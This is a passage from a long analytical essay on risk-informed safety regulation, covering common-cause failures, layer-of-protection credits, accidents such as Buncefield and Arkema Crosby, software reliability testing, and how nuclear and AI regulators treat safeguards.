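The compromise is persuasive. A rationalist has to estimate how wrong the calculation might be, and General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion shows how badly a capable company can misjudge that. Requiring a few independent layers regardless of the calculated risk limits the damage from such an error. Within a layer, a mistake does less harm, and risk assessment can avoid a lot of wasted effort. Regulatory Guide 1.174 broadly follows this pattern by making a reasonable balance among the layers a condition of relief.

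The argument about containments now applies to a real project. In November 2026 the NRC issued a permit for four small reactors next to a Dow chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. The design relies on tough ceramic coatings around the fuel particles, rather than a conventional containment building, to hold in the radioactive material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* condemns the permit as a sign of a "broken" regulator. A rationalist could accept the design if tests of the fuel were convincing enough, but a structuralist would ask what happens if the coatings fail.

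### Part 53 and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has now built a licensing route around risk assessment. Congress ordered it in 2019, and the agency finished the rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). They took effect on 29 April. The older rules assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request many exemptions. Part 53 applies to any technology, and companies can still choose the older routes.

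In a letter about the proposed version of the rules, the NRC (2024) explained that they would "credit" designs that respond slowly to an accident and release little radioactive material. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC officials hoped to complete reviews in 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. But the law firm Beveridge & Diamond warns in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* that the added flexibility requires more analysis from developers, who must build robust risk models and show that their designs meet the safety criteria.

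Such models will be hard to check because a new type of reactor has little operating history from which to take failure rates. In August 2026 the NRC revised its guidance on what makes a risk assessment acceptable for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. It issued the revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), only for trial use, as it had the first version in 2022. Companies can already apply under Part 53, but the agency is still testing how to judge their calculations.

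Part 53 is one piece of a much larger rewrite of the NRC's regulations. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to overhaul them by the end of 2026 (Executive Order 14300). The order also made it government policy to quadruple the country's nuclear fleet by 2050 (Martucci 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*). The NRC has since begun several dozen rulemakings.

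The largest, proposed in July 2026, could save the NRC and the industry up to $1.86 billion, Nuclear News reported. It would let companies use less formal quality assurance for less important equipment, and would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The NRC's chairman argues that the existing rules have not kept up with new technology or the country's energy needs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance promotes new reactors, but McGuire, commenting on its behalf, urged the agency to keep the protections for health and the environment.

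The agency is also narrowing the work of the committee that wrote the 1999 letter. Under a rule the agency announced in November 2026, the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supporting the change. The first reactor of a new type should therefore still get an independent review, but later ones may not.

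The most important proposal for regulatory credit in the July package may be a change to 10 CFR 50.59. This rule lets a company modify its plant without asking the NRC, provided the modification causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Under the proposal, companies could use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. That would make their reasoning easier to challenge. But the company would calculate the risk, apply the limit and benefit from the result, and the NRC might examine that result only at a later inspection. The agency expected to issue the final version in December 2026, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*.

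## Why do separate safeguards fail together, and how is that discounted?

Safeguards fail together when their failures share a cause, such as a flood, a failed power supply or a badly trained technician. The event tree for a reactor's generators and steam-driven pump left out these common-cause failures.

Suppose two identical pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both. Each pump then has a 0.001 chance of failing from a shared cause and a 0.009 chance of failing alone, so the chance that both fail is

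0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. This is the *beta-factor model*, in which beta is the shared fraction of failures, here 10%. More than nine-tenths of the result comes from the shared causes, so adding more identical pumps achieves very little.

| Identical pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
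| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A company with two pumps would gain more by halving beta to 5%, which cuts the chance that both fail to about 1 in 1,700. The same arithmetic applies to wrong-way risk in finance, where a slump is the shared cause.

### Where the shared fraction comes from

According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta factor became the standard model after it was adopted in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Most companies have too few failures of their own to measure beta, so they rely on expert judgement, nuclear records or a checklist. The NRC and the Idaho National Laboratory, for example, maintain a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants.

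The checklist in IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. The total score gives a beta of 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit, which decides whether to act, and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) point out in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that a single improvement, such as better separation of two sensors, usually leaves beta unchanged, so the company gets no credit for it.

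Hauge and colleagues also compared the usual values with experience. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, worked with plant staff to identify failures that had left a device unable to act, and counted how many of these shared a cause.

| Equipment | Dangerous hidden failures | Of these, with a shared cause | Beta in the 2013 industry handbook | Beta suggested by the study |
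|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure relief valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process sensors | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested beta values are two to four times the old ones. For two process sensors that each fail once in 100 attempts, increasing beta from 6% to 15% raises the chance that both fail from about 1 in 1,450 to about 1 in 640.

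Even with good records, beta is hard to estimate. In the Norwegian data, 54 level sensors failed. Three shared events caused 13 of those failures, disabling nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%. Treating each event as the loss of two sensors gives 13%, and a third method gives 18%. The researchers also counted failures as shared when the devices protected different parts of a plant, which tends to raise the estimate. Some installations had no shared failures for some types of equipment, while others had a great many, so an average may be badly wrong for any one site.

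SINTEF, the research institute that carried out the study, later revised its beta values in its *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), using much more field data. Nuclear analysts at the NRC and the Idaho laboratory warn of the opposite problem, that uncertainties in the modelling can exaggerate common-cause failure and distort risk-based decisions.

### Safeguards out of service at Bhopal

A failure rate for standby equipment means little if the company has switched the equipment off. On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of toxic gas, mostly methyl isocyanate, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists four safeguards that were unavailable: refrigeration for the storage tank, a scrubber, a flare tower to burn escaping gas,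 and a water curtain.

The plant had stopped the refrigeration in June and put the scrubber on standby on 23 October, according to the company's own investigation, as quoted by CPI(M) (2010), an Indian political party. The flare tower was out for maintenance, and the liquid in the tank was at 15 to 20°C instead of about 0°C. The scrubber's contents were warm the morning after the release, so it may have neutralised some of the gas, but not nearly enough. These safeguards might not have coped with so large a release even in working order, but the plant kept the chemical on site for months without them.

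Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts when in service, but are out of service for a tenth of the year. Each therefore has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 chance of not working when needed. Neither would work in about one accident in 84 if the outages are unrelated, or about one in 10 if the company takes both out of service at the same time. More reliable equipment would barely change either result.

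The French government's accident database, ARIA, stresses that safety barriers must stay effective over the long run, especially when money is tight. A shortage of money is a common cause of failure because it can affect the upkeep of every safeguard on a site. The repair deadlines in nuclear licences guard against such neglect.

### Buncefield's independent switch

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had two protections against overfilling a petrol tank. A gauge showed the level on a screen and triggered three alarms as the tank filled. A separate switch, set higher, was supposed to sound an alarm and close the incoming pipelines automatically.

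Early on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The three alarms stayed silent because they all relied on the gauge's reading. The switch did not work either, and petrol began to overflow about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded. The blast injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

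The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the report of the British regulators who oversee major-hazard sites, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after testing. The manufacturer did not explain this to the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to deter tampering. They installed the switch without it. The depot's staff tested the switch periodically, but without the padlock, a test could leave the switch unable to work.

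The switch had its own sensor and its own way of stopping the flow, so it would have looked independent on a diagram. But one contractor, Motherwell, installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and neither Motherwell nor the managers found out why. The investigators noted that staff relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Another busy petrol tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months.

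The last barrier was the bund, the dike around the tanks. The fire destroyed the sealant in its joints, and fuel and firefighting water leaked into the groundwater. Buncefield was an upper-tier site under the Seveso rules of the time, and its operator had stated in its safety report that it met industry codes, which required fire-resistant joints. COMAH Competent Authority investigators concluded that the operator could have found the fault by checking the bund's design while writing the report.

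### One wave at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded many of the power panels and stopped all the generators except at Unit 6, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's operator.

The Japanese parliament appointed a separate inquiry, NAIIC. According to its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the water destroyed the generators, the seawater pumps, the wiring, and the direct-current supply for instruments and controls at Units 1, 2 and 4. Staff lost lighting and gauges as well as cooling. The wave also washed away vehicles and scattered debris, which made it harder to bring in fire engines as replacement pumps.

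The generator that survived at Unit 6 was air-cooled, so it did not need seawater pumps. Extra seawater-cooled generators at the same height, with the same pumps, would probably have failed with the others. The single-failure criterion does not reveal this weakness.

NAIIC found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators made no rule about this risk, and TEPCO took no protective steps.

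### Four credits and one flood

Chemical companies often use *layer of protection analysis* to decide whether they have enough safeguards. An analyst estimates how often something starts an accident, then credits each safeguard with reducing the accident's frequency by a round number, often a factor of ten. The company compares the resulting frequency with a target and adds safeguards if it is too high.

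A layer normally has to pass four tests to earn credit. It must be specific, which means it can stop the accident in question by itself. It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of every other credited layer. It must be dependable enough to justify its credit. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check its performance through records, reviews or tests. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body whose book on the method is a standard reference, condenses these into three: effective, independent and auditable.

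Arkema, a chemical company, used the method in 2013 for its plant in Crosby, Texas, which stored organic peroxides. Some of these decompose and catch fire unless refrigerated. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board later reconstructed the analysis in *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018). Arkema's team rated the risk from a long power cut intolerable without safeguards. It gave two credits for emergency generators, one for a liquid nitrogen cooling system and one for the ability to move the peroxides to another cold store or a refrigerated trailer. The four credits lowered the estimated risk to a tolerable level, so the team recommended nothing more.

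If each credit is a factor of ten and a power cut of several hours happens once in five years, the calculation is

0.2 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.00002 a year,

or one fire in 50,000 years.

In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of the site with more than five feet of water. The flood reached the main transformers, and workers had to turn off the generators for their own safety. The water also covered the nitrogen pipes and disabled the forklifts and trucks, which left three of the nine loaded trailers stranded on low ground. All three lost refrigeration and burned. Emergency crews deliberately burned the other six because nobody could safely check or unload them. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week.

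Suppose a flood that deep comes once in 1,000 years. It causes the power cut and disables every backup, so none of the four credits applies. The frequency of a fire from flooding alone is then 0.001 a year, which is 50 times the frequency from ordinary power cuts.

Arkema's own manual listed floods among the events that can start an accident, and did not allow credit for any safeguard that the starting event could disable. The rule was sound, but the 2013 team did not record flooding as a scenario, and company policy did not then require it to. Long-serving employees could not remember water deeper than two feet. The CSB thought the safeguards would probably have worked in a 100-year flood, but the actual flood was more severe.

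The French rule for building plans, which tests whether a site stays safe without its best barrier, would not have helped here either, because the flood disabled the other barriers too. An analyst has to start with the flood and ask what would still work.

### Sharing a sensor, an operator or a controller

Buncefield shows how the independence test should limit credit. Suppose a tank's gauge sticks during filling once every ten years. An analyst might credit an operator's response to the gauge's alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk and a separate switch with a hundredfold reduction, which gives one overflow every 10,000 years. But the alarm won't sound if the gauge is stuck, so it should get no credit, and the correct figure is one overflow every 1,000 years. If the company's target is one every 10,000 years, it needs another layer with its own sensor.

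Two alarms with separate sensors still count as one layer if they depend on the same operator. An operator who is away from the control room or has misunderstood what is happening may miss both.

Controllers are harder to judge. The strict approach gives no credit for a second function in a controller that has already failed or already earned credit. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, is more lenient. It allows a company to count up to two layers in an ordinary control system, or one if a fault in that system started the accident, and limits each to a tenfold risk reduction. The lenient approach makes sense if sensors and valves fail much more often than the controller, but a fault in the controller's software can disable both functions at once.

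Analysts rarely list maintenance contractors, budgets or managers as shared components, although these linked the failures at Buncefield. Hauge and colleagues call such links *coupling factors*. A calibration error, for example, becomes a common-cause failure when one technician repeats it for every sensor on a vessel. Using different types of equipment can break the link, but technicians then get less practice with each type and may make more mistakes.

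### Are the round numbers cautious enough?

Defenders of layer of protection analysis say its round numbers are meant to be conservative. A layer credited with failing once in 10 attempts may fail only once in 50, which leaves room for some shared failures. With two such layers and a beta of 10%, the chance that both fail is 0.002 + 0.018² = 0.0023, or about 1 in 430. The analysis would have given 1 in 100, which is conservative in this case.

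The margin disappears as the number of layers grows. Four layers with a factor of ten each would be credited with a combined failure chance of 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of their failures have a cause that disables all four (a beta of 10%), the true chance is about 1 in 500, 20 times the credited figure. That beta is probably too high for layers of very different kinds, and a shared cause often disables only some of them. But even with a beta of 1%, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000, still twice the credited figure.

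The defence also depends on each layer being at least as good as its credit. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months, a rate of about 50 a year, whereas analysts commonly assume that an instrument fails once in ten years. Not every one of those failures could have caused an overflow, but the gap is far too large for rounding to cover. Analysts might have credited the switch with a factor of 10 or 100, but it deserved no credit while its lever was unsecured.

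The round numbers seem cautious enough for one or two layers that a company tests properly and keeps in service. For more layers than that, a regulator should cap the combined credit, much as the Basel Committee's 20% floor does for collateral. A company could then exceed the cap only by showing that its layers share no important cause of failure. It would get no extra credit for adding a fifth safeguard to four that the same flood could reach.

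## How much credit do regulators give to software?

Regulators usually limit the credit they give to software, because a second copy of a program has the same faults as the first. The copies therefore share nearly all the failures that come from the program itself, whereas two identical pumps might share a tenth of their failures (a beta factor of 10%).

A spare pump helps because two pumps usually wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and its wrong answers come from mistakes in writing or specifying it, so every copy gives the same wrong answer to the same input. Suppose a reactor's protection software does not recognise one unusual combination of pressure and temperature as dangerous. Running the software on four separate computers protects the plant well against a broken computer, but all four will miss that combination.

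Engineers also can't add a safety margin to software as they can to a steel beam. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress is too high. They add that equally complex electronics without software would be about as hard to check.

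### What testing can show

If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a system failing exactly that often would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
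|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |

The tests must be representative, with each situation coming up as often as it will in real use. The calculation therefore doesn't cover attackers who choose inputs to make the system fail. The tester also needs a reliable way to tell whether each answer is right.

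A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support the 1-in-1,000 claim at 95% confidence from 3,000 to about 4,700. If programmers then fix the fault, the cautious course is to restart the count from zero, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault.

Some requirements are far too strict for such tests to verify. Critical aircraft systems, for example, must commonly have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or 340,000 years on one computer.

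### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could show very high reliability before a system had been in use for a very long time. Someone with no prior opinion of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Greater confidence requires strong evidence from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini found each likely source too weak.

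Debugging provides some evidence that software is reliable, but with diminishing returns, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The developer's record also provides evidence. If a method has produced ten successes in ten projects, a simple statistical rule puts the chance of an eleventh at 11/12, or 92%, which is far too low. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may still misdescribe the real world. Combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

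One objection is that some complex software has proved extremely reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this only from running many switches, and the argument concerns what a regulator can know before the software is in use.

Fast computers have also made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. They argue that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the answers, and more runs on a faulty test rig do not remove that doubt.

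Critics disagree about what the argument implies. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether because they think people delude themselves by using them. Others think the argument supports aviation's practice of certifying software on the quality of its development. The aviation standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini answer that nobody can say which development practices are good enough without some estimate of how often the resulting systems fail.

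The 1993 argument still looks sound, but it concerns the evidence for a program's reliability and does not show that the program is unreliable. A regulator who accepts it can still give software as much credit as the evidence supports.

### The British cap and Sizewell B

Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft of British nuclear guidelines that capped the credit for safety-critical software. Nobody could assume that such software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A company would need about 30,000 representative tests to support even that figure.

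The protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast, needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Software limited to 1 in 10,000 could not provide that alone. The station has a computer-based primary system and a simpler secondary system that does not use software. With the primary system at the cap, the secondary one could fail at most once in 1,000 demands:

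1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

This works only if the two systems fail independently. If a shared cause, such as a wrongly calibrated sensor, disabled both once in a million demands, the total probability of failure would be 1.1 in a million, eleven times the target.

Requirements have since become stricter. The protection system for the UK EPR, a later reactor design, had to have a failure probability of no more than 1 in a billion, and Littlewood and Strigini found that methods for demonstrating such reliability had not improved to match. Finland's rules, as quoted in an older report from the regulator STUK, required a reactor's emergency shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence".

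A fixed cap is crude because it treats a few lines of code with no operating system the same as a much larger program. Other writers often attribute a fixed limit to Littlewood and Strigini, who say they never proposed one and that a single limit for every system would be absurd. But a cap has the useful side effect that a company that reaches it can earn more credit only by adding a different kind of protection, which also helps if the estimate for the software is wrong.

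### Limits in the process industry

The process industry's cap is much lower. IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protection layer in an ordinary control system, which 29 failure-free tests would support. To claim more, a company must build the layer as a dedicated safety system.

The parent standard, IEC 61508, has four levels for such systems. At the highest level, the permitted chance of failure on demand is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The standard recommends stricter development practices at each higher level. Following them does not prove that the software achieves the matching failure rate, but a company can still earn credit for that rate without anyone having measured it. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still could not agree on what a company may claim for having followed the practices.

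### The American rule on shared software faults

The United States requires an analysis instead of setting a numerical cap. Under a policy the NRC adopted in 1993, a company proposing a digital protection system had to assume that a shared fault disabled it, then work through each event in the plant's accident analysis. The company could use realistic assumptions for the rest of the plant. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a *diverse* means of protection, one unlikely to fail from the same fault.

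The backup does not have to be safety-related, provided it is good enough to work under the accident conditions. Operators may also start it by hand if they have time. Ordinary equipment can therefore receive credit here that it generally can't in the accident analysis described earlier.

In August 2022, the NRC's staff proposed letting companies use risk calculations to justify leaving out a diverse automatic backup (Dorman 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*). The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. A company may now show that a shared failure would not add significant risk, or that other measures adequately prevent it or limit its effects. If it can show neither, it must provide a diverse backup (Veil 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*).

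For the equipment that matters most to safety, the staff would not give credit based on a calculation that better design had made a shared software failure less likely. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to estimate that probability reliably. The company is instead expected to use a bounding value, a figure set high enough to cover the uncertainty.

The most cautious bounding value is 1, which assumes that the software always fails. Suppose an accident happens once in 10 million years and, without a backup, the software failure would lead to core damage. The added core damage frequency is then 1 in 10 million a year, well below the NRC's usual limit of 1 in 1 million for a small change. If the accident happens once in 10,000 years, the added risk is 100 times that limit, and the company needs a backup or another adequate measure. With this bounding value, the company can get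 relief because the accident is rare, but it gets no credit for its own opinion of its programmers.

The commissioners also loosened a requirement that the staff had wanted to keep. Under it, operators must have displays and controls, independent of the digital system, for starting critical functions such as cooling the core. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a risk-based version of this rule. Dorman called that impractical because, without such controls, operators could not take over if the software failed. The final policy nevertheless lets a company propose another approach if the plant has "a commensurate level of safety". Another approach is easier to justify for a reactor that cools itself without pumps or operators than for most existing plants.

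### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Engineers can also diversify the software itself by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and using the majority output. If three programs each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, a majority would fail only about three times in a million demands.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th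 program they had already checked heavily.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests.

| Programs failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
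| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The excess is much greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together in 704 tests, when independence predicts fewer than one.

Some students had made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared some of them.

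Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. The second program still cuts failures tenfold, but an analyst who assumed independence would credit it with a thousandfold cut.

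The experiment was limited to one small problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of inaccuracy. The researchers had claimed only that the combined reliability of multiple versions may be lower than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. That conclusion is hard to dispute, and it favours the Sizewell B approach, in which the second system uses a different technology.

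Cost used to discourage companies from writing several versions. Language models have made it much cheaper, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But versions written by one model, or by models trained on similar text, may well share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Machine learning in safety functions

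In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles on AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They wrote that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. An analyst therefore has no accepted failure probability to put in an event tree. The document is neither guidance nor a requirement, but it shows how the three agencies approach the problem.

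They sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. An AI that helps design a safety system could introduce a dangerous error, but engineers have time to check its output. An AI that runs a protection algorithm may act before anyone can check, so either it must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage when it doesn't.

The regulators prefer to get reliability from the system around the AI. If a conventional device allows only safe outputs, the AI's errors matter much less, and the credit can go to the device. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A simple controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one, whatever the navigation system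 or an operator commands.

A person is a less dependable backup. The regulators warn that staff who see an AI perform well for months may stop checking it. They also note that one AI system used at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them.

The regulators go further on testing and write that the complexity of most AI systems makes it impossible to gain "any significant assurance" of safety from testing alone. This seems too strong as a general statement. The 3,000-test calculation does not depend on what is inside the system, so it works for a neural network as well as for a simple program, provided the network stays fixed and the tests are representative. The regulators' better point is that these conditions often fail. Retraining can make old test results worthless, and a plant may produce data unlike anything in the tests.

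Nuclear regulators have been slow to write specific rules for AI. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. According to NRC staff slides, a contractor recommended new guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design in safety systems. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, said that verifying whether an AI's decisions can be explained was "a little more nuanced" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) found that regulators recognised the need to govern AI but had taken few concrete measures.

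In November 2026 the NRC still described its 2024 review as a foundation for future work. Its current project with France and Germany concerns language software that helps regulators analyse event reports, not AI that protects a reactor. A company wanting to put a neural network in an American protection system would therefore have to satisfy the existing policy on shared software faults. Since it could not get credit for a low estimated failure rate, it would probably need a diverse backup wherever a failure would add significant risk.

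## Do today's AI rules lower a model's obligations because of its safeguards?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not let a developer move a model into a lighter tier by adding safeguards, just as a chemical company cannot lower its Seveso tier by installing a better scrubber. Under these laws, safeguards mainly help developers meet duties that apply anyway. They matter much more in developers' own safety frameworks, where they can determine whether a company releases a dangerous model.

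### Contesting the European classification

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets the provider argue in that notification that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines mainly accept the argument that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider has to prove this with benchmark results or forecasts that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The standard changes over time because the comparison is with the best models of the day.

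Suppose two providers each train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. One shows that its model scores far below the leading models, so it may avoid having the model classified as posing systemic risk. The other has a leading model and shows that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, but it can't avoid the classification. The Commission says that mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are not suitable grounds for an exemption, because the model still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The second provider can, however, count its filters towards its duty under Article 55 to reduce those risks.

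The wording of Article 52(2) leaves some room for dispute. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so a provider could call it one of the model's "specific characteristics", which would be harder to say of a separate filter. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's reading has the same justification as the Seveso tier. A provider that left the class would no longer have to evaluate the model or report serious incidents, and those evaluations and reports could reveal a failed safeguard.

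The duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's case. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Article 52, as published by the European Commission, allows the provider to ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission then applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Safeguards are not among them, although a provider that restricts access could point to a smaller number of users. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as having systemic risk, but it does not appear to have published any decision on an Article 52(2) argument.

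### Lighter treatment for similar models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers may sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, can give a provider a small reduction in its duties. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) matters only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk, according to the European Commission.

Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a provider may skip this step if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the Code. The two models must perform comparably on benchmarks and resemble each other in other ways, such as architecture. A provider usually has this information only about its own models, so the exemption mostly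 helps companies that release a series of similar ones. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider of a "similarly safe or safer" model also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

This gives credit for similarity to an older model more than for safeguards. A company could hardly call a new model similarly safe if it had removed the old one's filters, but it would get no extra credit for better ones. The condition that the older model has itself been shown to comply is important because, without it, a company could compare each update only with the one before. Small differences could then add up, as small increases in risk can at a nuclear plant.

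A signatory may also skip outside evaluation if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. That exemption is harder to defend, because a shortage of evaluators has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

### California, New York and Congress

Adding safeguards can't bring a developer below the compute and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53, or the compute threshold in New York's amended law. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and the developer can give safeguards a lot of weight in that framework.

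For example, OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under both SB 53 and the EU's Code. Under the framework, OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers by what they can do, then judges the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, the company may not deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. The state therefore requires a framework, but the company decides how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

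The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would give the decision to officials. If officials judged a model with its filters on, a developer with good safeguards could get permission it would otherwise be refused.

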